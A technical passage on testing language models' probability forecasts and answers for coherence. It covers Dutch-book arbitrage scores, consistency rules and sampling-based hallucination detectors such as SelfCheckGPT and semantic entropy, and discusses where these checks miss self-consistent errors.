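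GPT-4o mini, a small model without o1-mini's training in reasoning, shows that the easier rules can be misleading. On the news questions, it failed less often than o1-mini on all seven rules that can be satisfied by always answering 50%, and more often on all three that this strategy breaks. It failed 43% of the negation sets, compared with 52% for o1-mini, but 88% of the conditional sets, compared with 66%. Its Brier score of 0.185 shows that it wasn't merely guessing. Testing only negation and paraphrase would still have ranked the two models in the opposite order from testing only the conditional rules.

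Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster will find it hard to satisfy many rules at once without a consistent picture of the world, but that picture could still be false. For example, a forecaster could treat every base event as a separate coin toss, giving each one 50%, any two together 25%, and at least one of the two 75%. As long as the base events have no logical connection, this forecaster passes all ten rules, yet its Brier score on the base questions is 0.25. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's answers to make them more coherent, its accuracy did not reliably improve.

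### Why other tests gave different results

A year later, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) found much less incoherence. Their paper, *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark that tests models on forecasting live events from the prediction market Kalshi. They concluded that most models already handle the logical structure of forecasting questions reliably.

One test used events whose outcomes form a chain. For example, Bitcoin cannot end 2026 above $220,000 without also being above $200,000, so the lower threshold should get at least as high a probability. The models put the probabilities of neighbouring outcomes in the right order between 90% and 99.9% of the time. The other test used events, such as a championship, where exactly one of the listed outcomes must occur. Every model's probabilities added up to 1, within a small tolerance, more than 99% of the time.

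The biggest difference from the earlier test is how the researchers asked for probabilities. In Prophet Arena, a model receives all the possible outcomes of an event in one prompt and gives all the probabilities in one answer, so it can make them add up to 100% as it writes them. The prompt also lists current market prices, which already add up to nearly 100%, so a model that stays near those prices will look coherent. Paleka and colleagues asked each question separately, which tests whether a model gives compatible answers without access to its earlier ones.

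Prophet Arena also used fewer and easier rules. Neither of its measures involves conditional probabilities, and its chain measure is similar to the consequence rule, one of the two rules o1-mini broke least often. It tested newer models too, including OpenAI's GPT-5, so part of the improvement may be real.

The Prophet Arena results also show that coherent forecasts can be inaccurate. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had the best score for making probabilities add up, although the gap between the best and worst models was only 0.3 percentage points. Its Brier score of 0.303 was the worst of all the models Yang and colleagues tested, and worse than always answering 50%.

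Paleka and colleagues report that a study by Raj and co-authors (2023) found little or no correlation between how consistently models answered paraphrased questions and how often they were right. This is compatible with the link between consistency and accuracy found in the forecasting tests. The study's questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and a model that has learned a misconception is likely to give the same wrong answer however the question is worded. The study also relied on paraphrases, and the paraphrase rule predicted accuracy poorly in the forecasting tests too, with a correlation of 0.13 on news questions. Agreement between paraphrases can be a weak sign of accuracy even if agreement between conditional probabilities is a stronger one.

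### Forecasts that change the outcome

All ten rules assume that a forecast has no effect on the event. Suppose instead that a bank's customers trust a forecaster who publishes the chance that the bank will collapse this month. If the forecaster publishes 5%, the customers leave their money in the bank, and the chance of collapse is 5%. If the forecaster publishes 90%, they rush to withdraw their savings and the chance rises to 90%, so either forecast is right once it is published.

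Suppose a tester asks the forecaster for a figure to publish, words the question in two ways, and gets 5% and 90%. This breaks the paraphrase rule, but both answers could be correct. The proof that a violation contains an error assumes that the correct answer is the same in both cases, and here it depends on which figure the forecaster publishes. If the forecaster offered bets at both prices, a bettor could still make a sure profit, because the bank will either collapse or survive, but that profit would not prove that one of the forecasts was wrong.

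Sometimes no published forecast can be right, because publishing it changes the real chance. For example, regulators might rescue the bank whenever the published chance of collapse is 50% or more, which reduces the real chance to 10%, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves it at 80%. A forecaster that publishes an 80% chance of collapse and a 20% chance of survival passes the negation check, but its forecast is wrong once the regulators react to it.

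A tester can make the ordinary rules apply again by asking a more specific question, such as how likely the bank is to collapse if nobody publishes a forecast. But the customers and regulators will be reading a published forecast, so the answer describes a situation they are not in.

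## Checking a whole set of answers at once

Each of the ten rules covers only a few forecasts at a time, so a set of answers can pass every check and still be impossible as a whole. Suppose three parties are competing for a majority in parliament, which at most one of them can win, and a model gives each party a 50% chance. Any two of these answers are compatible, because two parties could each have a 50% chance if the third had none. But the three add up to 150%, and the total can't be more than 100%.

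A bettor needs all three answers to make a sure profit. Suppose a ticket on each party pays a third of a dollar if that party wins a majority, so the total stake is $1. By the model's answers, each ticket is worth half its payout, so the bettor can sell the model all three for 50 cents. At most one ticket pays out, which costs the bettor 33.3 cents and leaves at least 16.7 cents, or 1/6 of the total stake. With tickets on only two of the parties, the bettor could at best be sure of breaking even.

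*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor believes that a disease appears only in people who have at least two of three genes, and studies find each gene in 60% of patients. Any two of these percentages fit the hypothesis, but all three together do not, because patients would then have 1.8 of the genes on average, and the hypothesis requires every patient to have at least two.

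Plain statements can clash in the same way. Suppose a house has two rooms, and a report claims that Ann and Ben are in different rooms, as are Ben and Cara, and Ann and Cara. Any two of these claims can be true together, but not all three. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) uses a general version of this puzzle to prove that checking every pair of claims is not enough. With ten people and nine rooms, a report could make 45 claims, one for each pair of people, that the two are in different rooms. The claims cannot all be true, but any 44 of them can, because the two people in the omitted claim could share a room. A checker would therefore have to consider all 45 together to find the contradiction.

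### Finding the best set of bets

In the 1930s, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved a theorem that can be used to check a whole set of probabilities. It applies to any finite set of events whose logical relationships are known. A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a profit against someone's stated probabilities. The theorem shows that no Dutch book exists if and only if a single probability distribution over the possible outcomes would produce all the stated probabilities. A tester can therefore search for the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit. If even that set guarantees no profit, the probabilities are coherent.

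In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar turn this search into a calculation. They first divide the future into atoms, the most detailed outcomes that the events can distinguish. The parliamentary example has four atoms, since any of the three parties could win a majority or none could. They then build an incidence matrix M, with a 1 where an event happens in an atom and a 0 where it doesn't. The table shows the matrix for the three parties, with the bettor's profit in each atom underneath.

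| Event | Stated probability | Atom: A wins | Atom: B wins | Atom: C wins | Atom: nobody wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins a majority | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B wins a majority | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C wins a majority | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bettor's profit | n/a | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event i, which is positive for a bet on the event and negative for a bet against it. If the model gives the event a probability of pᵢ, the bet costs bᵢpᵢ and pays bᵢ if the event happens. In atom j, the bettor's total profit is the sum of bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) over all the events. The arbitrage profit is the worst of these totals, for the stakes that make the worst total as large as possible:

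arbitrage profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1

This is a linear program, meaning that the quantity to maximise and all the limits are built from weighted sums of the unknowns. Standard software can solve it. The limit on total stakes keeps the profit finite. Paleka and colleagues used changing prices and logarithms to do this, so their scores are not comparable with these. For example, probabilities of 50% for a statement and 60% for its negation score 0.05 here and about 0.01 on their scale.

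The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent forecast, measured by the largest change to any single probability. For the three parties, the nearest coherent forecast gives each one 33.3%, so each probability changes by 1/6, the same as the profit.

Suppose some coherent forecast differs from the model's answers by at most 10 percentage points. If that forecast were right, a bettor staking $1 in total would expect to gain at most 10 cents. A guaranteed gain can't be larger than an expected one, so the guaranteed profit can't exceed the distance from the model's answers to the nearest coherent forecast. The minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, shows that the best bets always reach this limit.

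The true probabilities are coherent, so they are at least as far from the model's answers as the nearest coherent forecast is. At least one answer must therefore be wrong by at least the arbitrage profit. Here, the model is wrong by at least 16.7 percentage points about at least one of the three parties, even though we don't know their true chances.

### Which answers clash

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their data, which they chose because the answers were unusually incoherent. They asked a model about a stock's next daily return, measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the stock's returns usually vary. The model gave a 40.00% chance that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and a 38.33% chance that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 78.33%, but the model gave an 81.67% chance of a return between −1 and 1.

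The best strategy is to buy a third of a ticket on each of the two narrow ranges, for about 26.11 cents in total, and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for about 27.22 cents. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects on one narrow range and pays out the same amount on the wide one. If it falls outside, no ticket pays out. The bettor keeps 1.11 cents either way, an arbitrage profit of 0.0111.

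The tester can tell from these bets which three answers are inconsistent, but not which of them is wrong. The forecast for the wide range may be 3.34 points too high, or the forecast for one of the narrow ranges may be 3.34 points too low. The nearest coherent forecast changes all three by 1.11 points only because that keeps the largest change as small as possible, so it isn't evidence that the model made three small mistakes.

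The score doesn't measure how many mistakes a model makes either. When a tester combines two unrelated sets of questions, the combined score is the higher of the two scores, not their sum. A model with one bad clash can therefore get the same score as a model with ten equally bad ones. To find every clash, a tester has to set aside the answers in the worst one and run the calculation again.

### Fifteen models and a hundred stock-days

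For their main study, the researchers drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and picked two stocks on each, for a total of 100 stock-days. They showed each model a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or more. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as a return that is either below −1 or at least 1.

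The models answered each question in a separate session, as they would if different users were asking. The researchers built every event from the same four ranges, so they knew exactly how the events were related. They did not need a model to write paraphrases or reject faulty questions, which removed a source of false alarms found in the earlier forecasting tests.

They sent 15 models a total of 365,100 queries, all but 19,600 of them to GPT-OSS-120B, a model that OpenAI released in August 2025 and that anyone can download. They chose it for the detailed experiments because it had seemed especially coherent in early trials on other data. It was also the most coherent model in the main test, with an average arbitrage profit of 0.002, ahead of much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest average, 0.199, which means that in an average set of 14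 answers, at least one had to be wrong by about 20 percentage points.

The models differed much less in accuracy. Their Brier scores ranged from 0.197 to 0.216, perhaps because a stock's next daily return is hard for anyone to predict. Of the 105 possible pairs among the 15 models, 101 showed a statistically clear difference in arbitrage profit, but only 32 showed one in Brier score. A coherence test can therefore tell models apart on a sample too small to show which is more accurate.

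The more coherent models were usually also more accurate (the rank correlation of 0.91 mentioned earlier). But some of the models were trained on data from after the test dates. A model that had memorized a stock's movements would be both accurate and perfectly coherent, so memorization could account for part of the correlation. GPT-OSS-120B could not have benefited from memorization, because it was released before the first test date.

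Someone looking for flaws in particular answers needs to know whether a model's incoherent answers are worse than its coherent ones. A correlation across models also doesn't show this, but *Latent Coherence* (2026) provides some evidence that they are. It tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, the basis of the expected evidence rule. Persistent incoherence was specific to particular items, and comparing the answers with the truth showed that it was a sign of error. It was unrelated to how long the models reasoned.

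### What made the forecasts less coherent

GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts were less consistent when the questions covered connected events. Andrews and Sarkar first asked the model for separate forecasts of two stocks' returns on the same day. They then added 16 questions about both stocks together, such as the chance that both returns would be below −1. The added questions raised the average arbitrage profit by 0.0024, which is more than the model's entire score in the main test.

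That comparison is not quite fair, because adding a question can raise the arbitrage profit but can never lower it. So the researchers also compared sets of the same size, each with four questions about one stock and four about both stocks. In the "linked" sets, the four joint questions covered every way that one stock's return could fall in a given range, so their probabilities should have added up to the model's forecast for that range. In the "dispersed" sets, the joint questions were spread over different ranges, so they did not have to add up in this way. The linked sets scored about 0.001 higher on average. In a similar test with two days instead of two stocks, the difference was about 0.002.

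Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added a short personal note to each question, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way." Most of the seven notes made the forecasts significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the arbitrage profit about tenfold. One of the two most harmful notes expressed optimism about the stock, and the other expressed a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. The gut-feeling note may have moved all the model's answers towards 70%, so that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to more than 100%.

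Adding useful information to the prompt didn't always help either. The forecasts became more coherent when the prompt listed how often past returns had fallen in each range. They became less coherent when it included instructions for the model to count those returns itself and use the proportions as a starting point, or when it included the company's name or a recent headline.

Chance does not explain much of this. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, and averaging the runs made its forecasts only slightly more coherent. Rounding doesn't explain it either, because the models gave their answers to four decimal places, which could produce a profit of 0.00005 at most.

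But when the researchers put all 14 questions in one query, the incoherence almost disappeared, and what remained was about as much as rounding would cause. This supports the explanation above for the near-perfect results in Prophet Arena, where the models also gave all their probabilities in one answer. Someone using coherence to look for errors should therefore ask the questions separately.

The researchers caution that all of these results come from forecasts of stock returns and may not hold elsewhere. They tested wording and linked questions only on GPT-OSS-120B, and they haven't shown that the 15 models would rank the same if the questions were asked differently. But the method does work without known outcomes. When they asked about a single day's return two, five and ten years after the original date, the average arbitrage profit was between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the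 profit for next-day forecasts.

### What passing the whole test proves

A set of answers can pass every rule on a list and still contain a mistake that some other rule would have caught. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests probabilities in pairs and acknowledges that passing every pairwise test would not show that one probability distribution could produce all of a model's answers.

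Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, argues that tests based on de Finetti's theorem do not have this gap. By the theorem, a Dutch book exists exactly when no probability distribution fits every answer. So once the linear program returns zero, some distribution fits them all, and no further test based on the laws of probability can find a contradiction in the same answers.

The guarantee covers only the answers already collected. If a tester asks about two of the three parties and gets 50% for each, the program returns zero, and the problem appears only when the tester asks about the third. The guarantee also depends on listing the atoms correctly. If the parties were competing for seats on a committee, and all three could win one, 50% for each would be coherent. A tester who assumed that only one could win would raise a false alarm.

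Andrews extends the argument to choices, using a theorem that the economist Sydney Afriat published in 1967. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and loaves cost $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When apples cost $2 and loaves cost $1, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, the other basket would have cost only $8, so the model has chosen each basket over the other when the other was cheaper.

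No fixed preferences can explain both choices, assuming that the model prefers more to less. A contradiction can also involve more than two choices, as when the model chooses one basket over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. By Afriat's theorem, a set of such choices fits some consistent preferences if and only if it contains no contradiction of this kind. A tester can therefore check all the choices together without deciding which preferences the model should have.

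Economists measure these contradictions by how much the budgets would have to shrink for the contradictions to disappear. A perfectly consistent buyer scores 1, and the buyer of apples and bread scores 0.8. Andrews reports that Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong (2023) gave GPT-3.5 budget problems about risk, time, sharing and food, and its average score was above 0.997 in each area. But each problem involved only two goods, and there were relatively few budgets to compare, so Andrews expects more contradictions in harder versions.

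A similar test checks whether one set of beliefs and one set of preferences can together explain a model's investments. Andrews found no record of anyone applying it to language models.

He also stresses that we can learn little from these theorems about whether beliefs are true or preferences are good. For example, a forecaster can be coherent while being certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

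### Why the calculation becomes expensive

The linear program is quick to solve when the list of atoms is short, but the list can grow very fast. In the stock study, each day's return could fall in one of four ranges, so a forecast covering h days had 4ʰ atoms. The researchers stopped at four days, which gave 256 atoms. Ten days would have given more than a million. Thirty yes-or-no questions with no logical connection have more than a billion atoms.

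A tester can sometimes avoid this by dividing the questions into unrelated groups and checking each group separately. The result is the same, because the score for the whole set is the highest of the groups' scores. If thirty questions fall into ten unrelated groups of three, the tester needs ten calculations with at most eight atoms each.

No such shortcut exists when the questions are all connected. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether a set of probabilities is coherent is NP-complete, which means that a correct solution is quick to confirm, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. The problem remains NP-complete even if each statement involves at most two basic facts. That restricted problem would be easy if all the probabilities were 100%, so the difficulty comes from the probabilities.

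Their proof shows that a fast method for checking coherence would give a fast way to solve a well-known hard puzzle. In one version of the puzzle, a school has to fit its exams into three time slots so that no student has two at once. Suppose a forecaster gives every exam a one-in-three chance of being in each slot, and is certain that no exam is in two slots and that exams with a student in common are never in the same one. These probabilities are coherent if and only if a workable timetable exists. If there is one, the school can make a second by moving every exam to the next slot, with the last slot moving to the first, and a third by doing so again. Choosing among the three timetables at random gives every exam a one-in-three chance of being in each slot. If there is no workable timetable, the probabilities are incoherent, because they imply that every exam is certain to have a slot and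 that no student has two exams at once.

Coherence is much easier to confirm once somebody has found the right outcomes. If m probabilities are coherent, some distribution over at most m + 1 outcomes produces them. For 20 forecasts, a list of at most 21 outcomes and their probabilities is enough to confirm coherence, even if billions of outcomes are possible.

Finger describes a method called column generation that takes advantage of this. It starts with a few atoms and repeatedly looks for another that would bring their combined probabilities closer to the stated ones. It stops when the probabilities match or when no remaining atom would help. The worst cases are still hard, but the program never has to write out the full list of atoms.

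Because coherence can be hard to determine, even a careful forecaster can be incoherent. *Dutch Book Arguments*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, discusses someone who has no idea whether a complicated statement is a logical truth. Giving it a 50% chance seems reasonable, but if the statement is a logical truth, its probability should be 100%, and someone who knew this could bet on it and be sure to win. The check would correctly flag 50% as an error, but that doesn't mean the forecaster reasoned badly from what they knew.

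### Long reports and the preface paradox

Another problem is that a large set of plain statements can be likely to contain an error even when each statement is very likely to be true. Suppose a model writes a report with 200 claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, independently of the others. The chance that all 200 are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one error is about 87%. The expected number of errors is two.

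If the model adds that its report probably contains a mistake, that statement is accurate. But if we drop "probably" and treat all 201 statements as flat assertions, they can't all be true. Either at least one of the 200 claims is false, or the statement that the report contains a mistake is false.

Philosophers call this the preface paradox. *The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes every statement in a new book. Readers have found mistakes in the author's earlier books, so the author also believes that something in this one is wrong. All of these beliefs seem sensible, but they cannot all be true. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief can be rational even though the whole set is not. He admits the "perhaps unwelcome implication" that the author must change some of these beliefs to have a rational set.

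Using probabilities avoids the contradiction. Giving each of the 200 claims a 99% chance of being true is consistent with giving an 87% chance that at least one is false. A tester checking a long report as a whole should therefore ask for probabilities, or at least not treat a general admission of error as a contradiction.

The number of statements in a contradiction also affects how much doubt it casts on each one. If some statements cannot all be true, their chances of being false must add up to at least 100%. When two statements contradict each other, their average chance of being false is therefore at least 50%. When it takes 201 statements to produce the contradiction, that minimum is only about 0.5%. The contradiction still proves that at least one statement is false, but it gives little reason to distrust any particular one.

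The 13% figure assumes that the claims are independent. If all 200 came from one database, and were all true if it was reliable and all false if it wasn't, the whole report would have a 99% chance of being right. If exactly two of the 200 were always false, and each claim was equally likely to be one of them, the chance would be zero. Unless the tester knows how the claims are connected, any answer from 0% to 99% is consistent with 99% confidence in each claim. Asking a model how likely its whole report is to be correct is therefore a weak check.

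Comparing the claims in pairs has a different drawback, because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. A report with 200 claims has 19,900 pairs, so a checker that wrongly flagged only one pair in a thousand would raise about 20 false alarms. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) makes a similar point that if one flagged pair is enough to label a whole document inconsistent, documents with more statements are more likely to get that label by mistake.

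Deleting the admission of error would remove the contradiction from the model's report but leave any false claims in place. A checker that only counted contradictions would therefore rate a report that claimed to be free of mistakes above an otherwise identical one that correctly warned readers to expect some.

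## Asking one model the same question many times

To check a set of forecasts, a tester needs several questions whose answers are logically connected. Often the tester has only one question, such as when a company was founded, but can still ask it repeatedly and compare the answers.

Finding errors this way assumes that a model will vary its answer when it hasn't learned the right one. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) explains why this is plausible. The text used to train a language model probably mentions the footballer Lionel Messi many times, so after the words "Lionel Messi is a", the model gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a low one. After "John Smith is a", no profession stands out, so the model spreads its probability over many, and its answer varies from sample to sample. Invented answers should therefore disagree with one another more often than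 answers the model has learned.

### Voting on the answer

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, used repeated sampling to get better answers, not to find bad ones. They showed a model a few solved problems with written reasoning, gave it a new problem and sampled 40 solutions. They then took the final answer from each solution, ignored the reasoning and chose the most common answer. If aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, the winner is the answer a with the highest count:

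winner = arg max over a of Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a)

Here 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if solution i gives the answer a, and 0 otherwise.

In one problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. When Google's PaLM always chose the most likely token, it subtracted only the first 20 miles and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by placing the second stop at mile 45 and subtracting 20. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer even when their reasoning differs, while mistaken ones agree less often.

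"Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models" reports that voting, or taking the most common answer among many samples, raised PaLM's accuracy on a set of school maths problems called GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. PaLM is long out of date. For checking, the more important finding is that the winning answer was right more often when a larger share of the samples agreed with it, so the paper suggests using agreement as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

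Voting can work even if the model is usually wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time but whose wrong answers are scattered. If, for example, seven wrong answers have a 10% chance each, the right answer will almost certainly win with enough samples. But if one wrong answer has a 40% chance, that answer will almost certainly win instead, and more samples make this more likely.

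### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Votes are easy to count when the answer is a number, but no two biographies of the same person will be identical. SelfCheckGPT, the method Manakul and colleagues propose, therefore checks one sentence at a time. The tester asks for a passage, then makes the same request 20 more times. For each sentence of the first passage, a language model judges whether each of the new passages supports it. A "yes" counts as 0, a "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. The score of sentence i is the average of these values, where N is the number of new passages and xᵢₙ is the value for passage n:

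S(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢₙ

If 18 of the 20 new passages fail to support a sentence, it scores 0.9 and is probably made up.

To test SelfCheckGPT, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. Annotators judged all 1,908 sentences and found 73% at least partly false. The researchers then measured how well SelfCheckGPT's scores ranked false sentences above true ones, on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 100. It got 93.4, compared with 73.0 for a random ranking. For picking out the true sentences, it got 67.1, compared with 27.0 at random.

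They also tried replacing the 20 new passages with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. The score for detecting false sentences barely improved, to 93.6, while the score for detecting true ones improved more, to 73.1. GPT-3's own new passages were therefore almost as useful as a reference text for finding its false sentences.

SelfCheckGPT can give a true sentence a high score, because a passage can fail to support a sentence without contradicting it. If the first passage correctly mentions someone's childhood illness and the others discuss only that person's career, the sentence about the illness gets a high score. Another version of the method compares the probability that a passage contradicts the sentence with the probability that it supports it, and ignores the possibility that it does neither. That version did almost as well, scoring 92.5 for false sentences.

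### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, focus on answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. For example, when asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes named the right variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

Their method has three steps. First, the tester samples several answers, usually ten. Next, a language model sorts them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one group when the question is about the capital of France. Finally, the tester calculates the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

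semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the groups, and p is the probability that an answer falls in a given group. A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can use them to estimate p. Otherwise, the tester can use the group's share of the samples as the estimate, which worked about as well in the experiments.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The semantic entropy is

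−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0, and ten answers with ten different meanings have an entropy of 2.30. Entropy doesn't always rank questions in the same order as the size of the largest group. A five-five split has an entropy of only 0.69, although its largest group is smaller than the group of seven.

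An entropy of 0 also doesn't mean the model would never answer differently. If it gives one answer 90% of the time, there is still a 35% chance that ten samples will all agree.

Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from 2023 on five sets of questions. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method would score 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated without grouping the answers by meaning averaged 0.69.

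Grouping can also cause false alarms. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others, the method put these in separate groups and flagged a likely confabulation, although both answers were right.

Because longer passages can cover different topics, the researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into 150 factual claims. They had a model write questions that each claim would answer, then compared new answers to those questions with the claim.

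Farquhar and colleagues warn that their method doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for instance because it was trained on a common misconception. But *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* calls answers with low semantic entropy "more trustworthy" and describes the method as ready for use as a safety gate in clinical work. If a model recommended the same wrong dose every time, its answers would have a semantic entropy of 0 and would pass that gate.

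### Errors that never change

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a mistake of this kind a self-consistent error. They took a model's answer at temperature 0 and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 had the same meaning and were wrong, the error was self-consistent. They called any other wrong answer an inconsistent error.

They then measured how well semantic entropy could distinguish each type of error from correct answers, using science questions from the SciQ dataset and general knowledge questions from TriviaQA. The table shows the AUROC for four models.

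| Model | SciQ, inconsistent errors | SciQ, self-consistent errors | TriviaQA, inconsistent errors | TriviaQA, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

The collapse follows almost directly from the definition. A self-consistent error has an entropy at or near 0, and no right answer can have an entropy below 0. Some right answers vary a little, so they look less certain than the errors, and a detector can therefore do worse than guessing.

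Other detectors also performed worse on these errors. The researchers trained small classifiers to recognise mistakes from a model's internal activity, which had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones. Training these classifiers requires answers that someone has already marked right or wrong.

Tan and colleagues also counted both types of error in nine models of different sizes, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. The researchers don't know what causes these errors, though they suggest misconceptions in the training data or biases introduced later in training.

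### Reasoning and repeated mistakes

Many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which may make their mistakes more alike. This is hard to test by comparing them with older models, which also differ in training and size. The single-author preprint *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its parameters.

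Althoubi collected 74,944 samples by asking eight models each of 1,171 questions eight times. Four of the eight were two sizes of Qwen3, each run with reasoning on and off, and the main comparison uses only these four.

The measure is the collision index, the probability that two wrong answers picked at random from a model's samples for one problem are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, the index is

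C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Suppose six of the eight samples are wrong, and four of those give 12, one gives 15 and one gives 20. The index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. It would be 1 if all six gave 12, and 0 if all six were different.

Switching reasoning on raised the average index in all ten comparisons, across two model sizes and five sets of questions. For the smaller model, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each.

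These averages cover different sets of problems, because the index needs at least two wrong answers to a problem. The smaller model gave that many on only 25 MATH-500 problems with reasoning on, compared with 117 when it was off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both settings produced at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in nine of the ten comparisons; the tenth had too few problems to count. Four of the ten original differences were individually too uncertain to rule out zero, so most of the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the results.

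On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed just under a third of the smaller model's errors both with reasoning on and with it off, even though voting should become less useful if wrong answers coincide more often. Accuracy rose by only 1.6 percentage points with reasoning on, compared with 5.0 points with reasoning off, because a single sample was already right 94.8% of the time with reasoning on, compared with 84.4% with it off.

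Reasoning has two effects that roughly cancel out. It makes wrong answers more alike, which hurts voting on problems where most samples are wrong. But it also makes such problems rarer. On average, most samples were wrong on 13.6% of problems with reasoning on, and on 36.9% with it off.

However, agreement may be less useful for finding errors when reasoning is on. On the four question sets other than MATH-500, the AUROC for agreement was 0.805 with reasoning on and 0.869 with it off for the smaller model, and 0.830 and 0.893 for the larger one. Althoubi does not claim that the same difference would appear between separate models. Giving more weight to votes the model seemed more confident about didn't help much. None of the 280 combinations of method, model and dataset beat a plain majority vote by a statistically significant margin.

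### High agreement on hard questions

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) shows that agreement among a model's answers can be weak evidence that they are correct when the questions are very hard. The audit, released in July 2026, uses 265,000 samples that students on a graduate computer science course drew from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with 50 samples for each question. The questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, a maths competition with whole-number answers.

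In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, the largest model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples. In those high-agreement cases, the answer was wrong 48% of the time. Across all cases, the model's most common answer was wrong 52% of the time, so the error rate was only four percentage points lower when agreement was high. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller version, did better when told to reason step by step, and 28% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. Across all the models, prompts and question sets, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness ranged from only 0.20 to 0.59.

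Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. Ding asked 48 GPQA questions again with the options shuffled. GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer had the same content in every order for only 35% of the questions, and the largest model's for 56%. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, whereas a model with no position preference would choose it 25% of the time.

Sampling 50 answers with the options in the same order repeats this bias 50 times. A tester can expose it by shuffling the options between samples, so that a model choosing by position gives different answers. Shuffling won't expose a mistaken belief about the science.

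The data have serious limits. The students wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded the exact model versions. Some GPQA questions may also be ambiguous or marked with the wrong answer, which would make a stable right answer look like a self-consistent error. Ding therefore ran 48 of the questions again on recorded versions of two of the models. The largest model again repeated its answers more often than GPT-4.1 mini did, although both were right 48% of the time.

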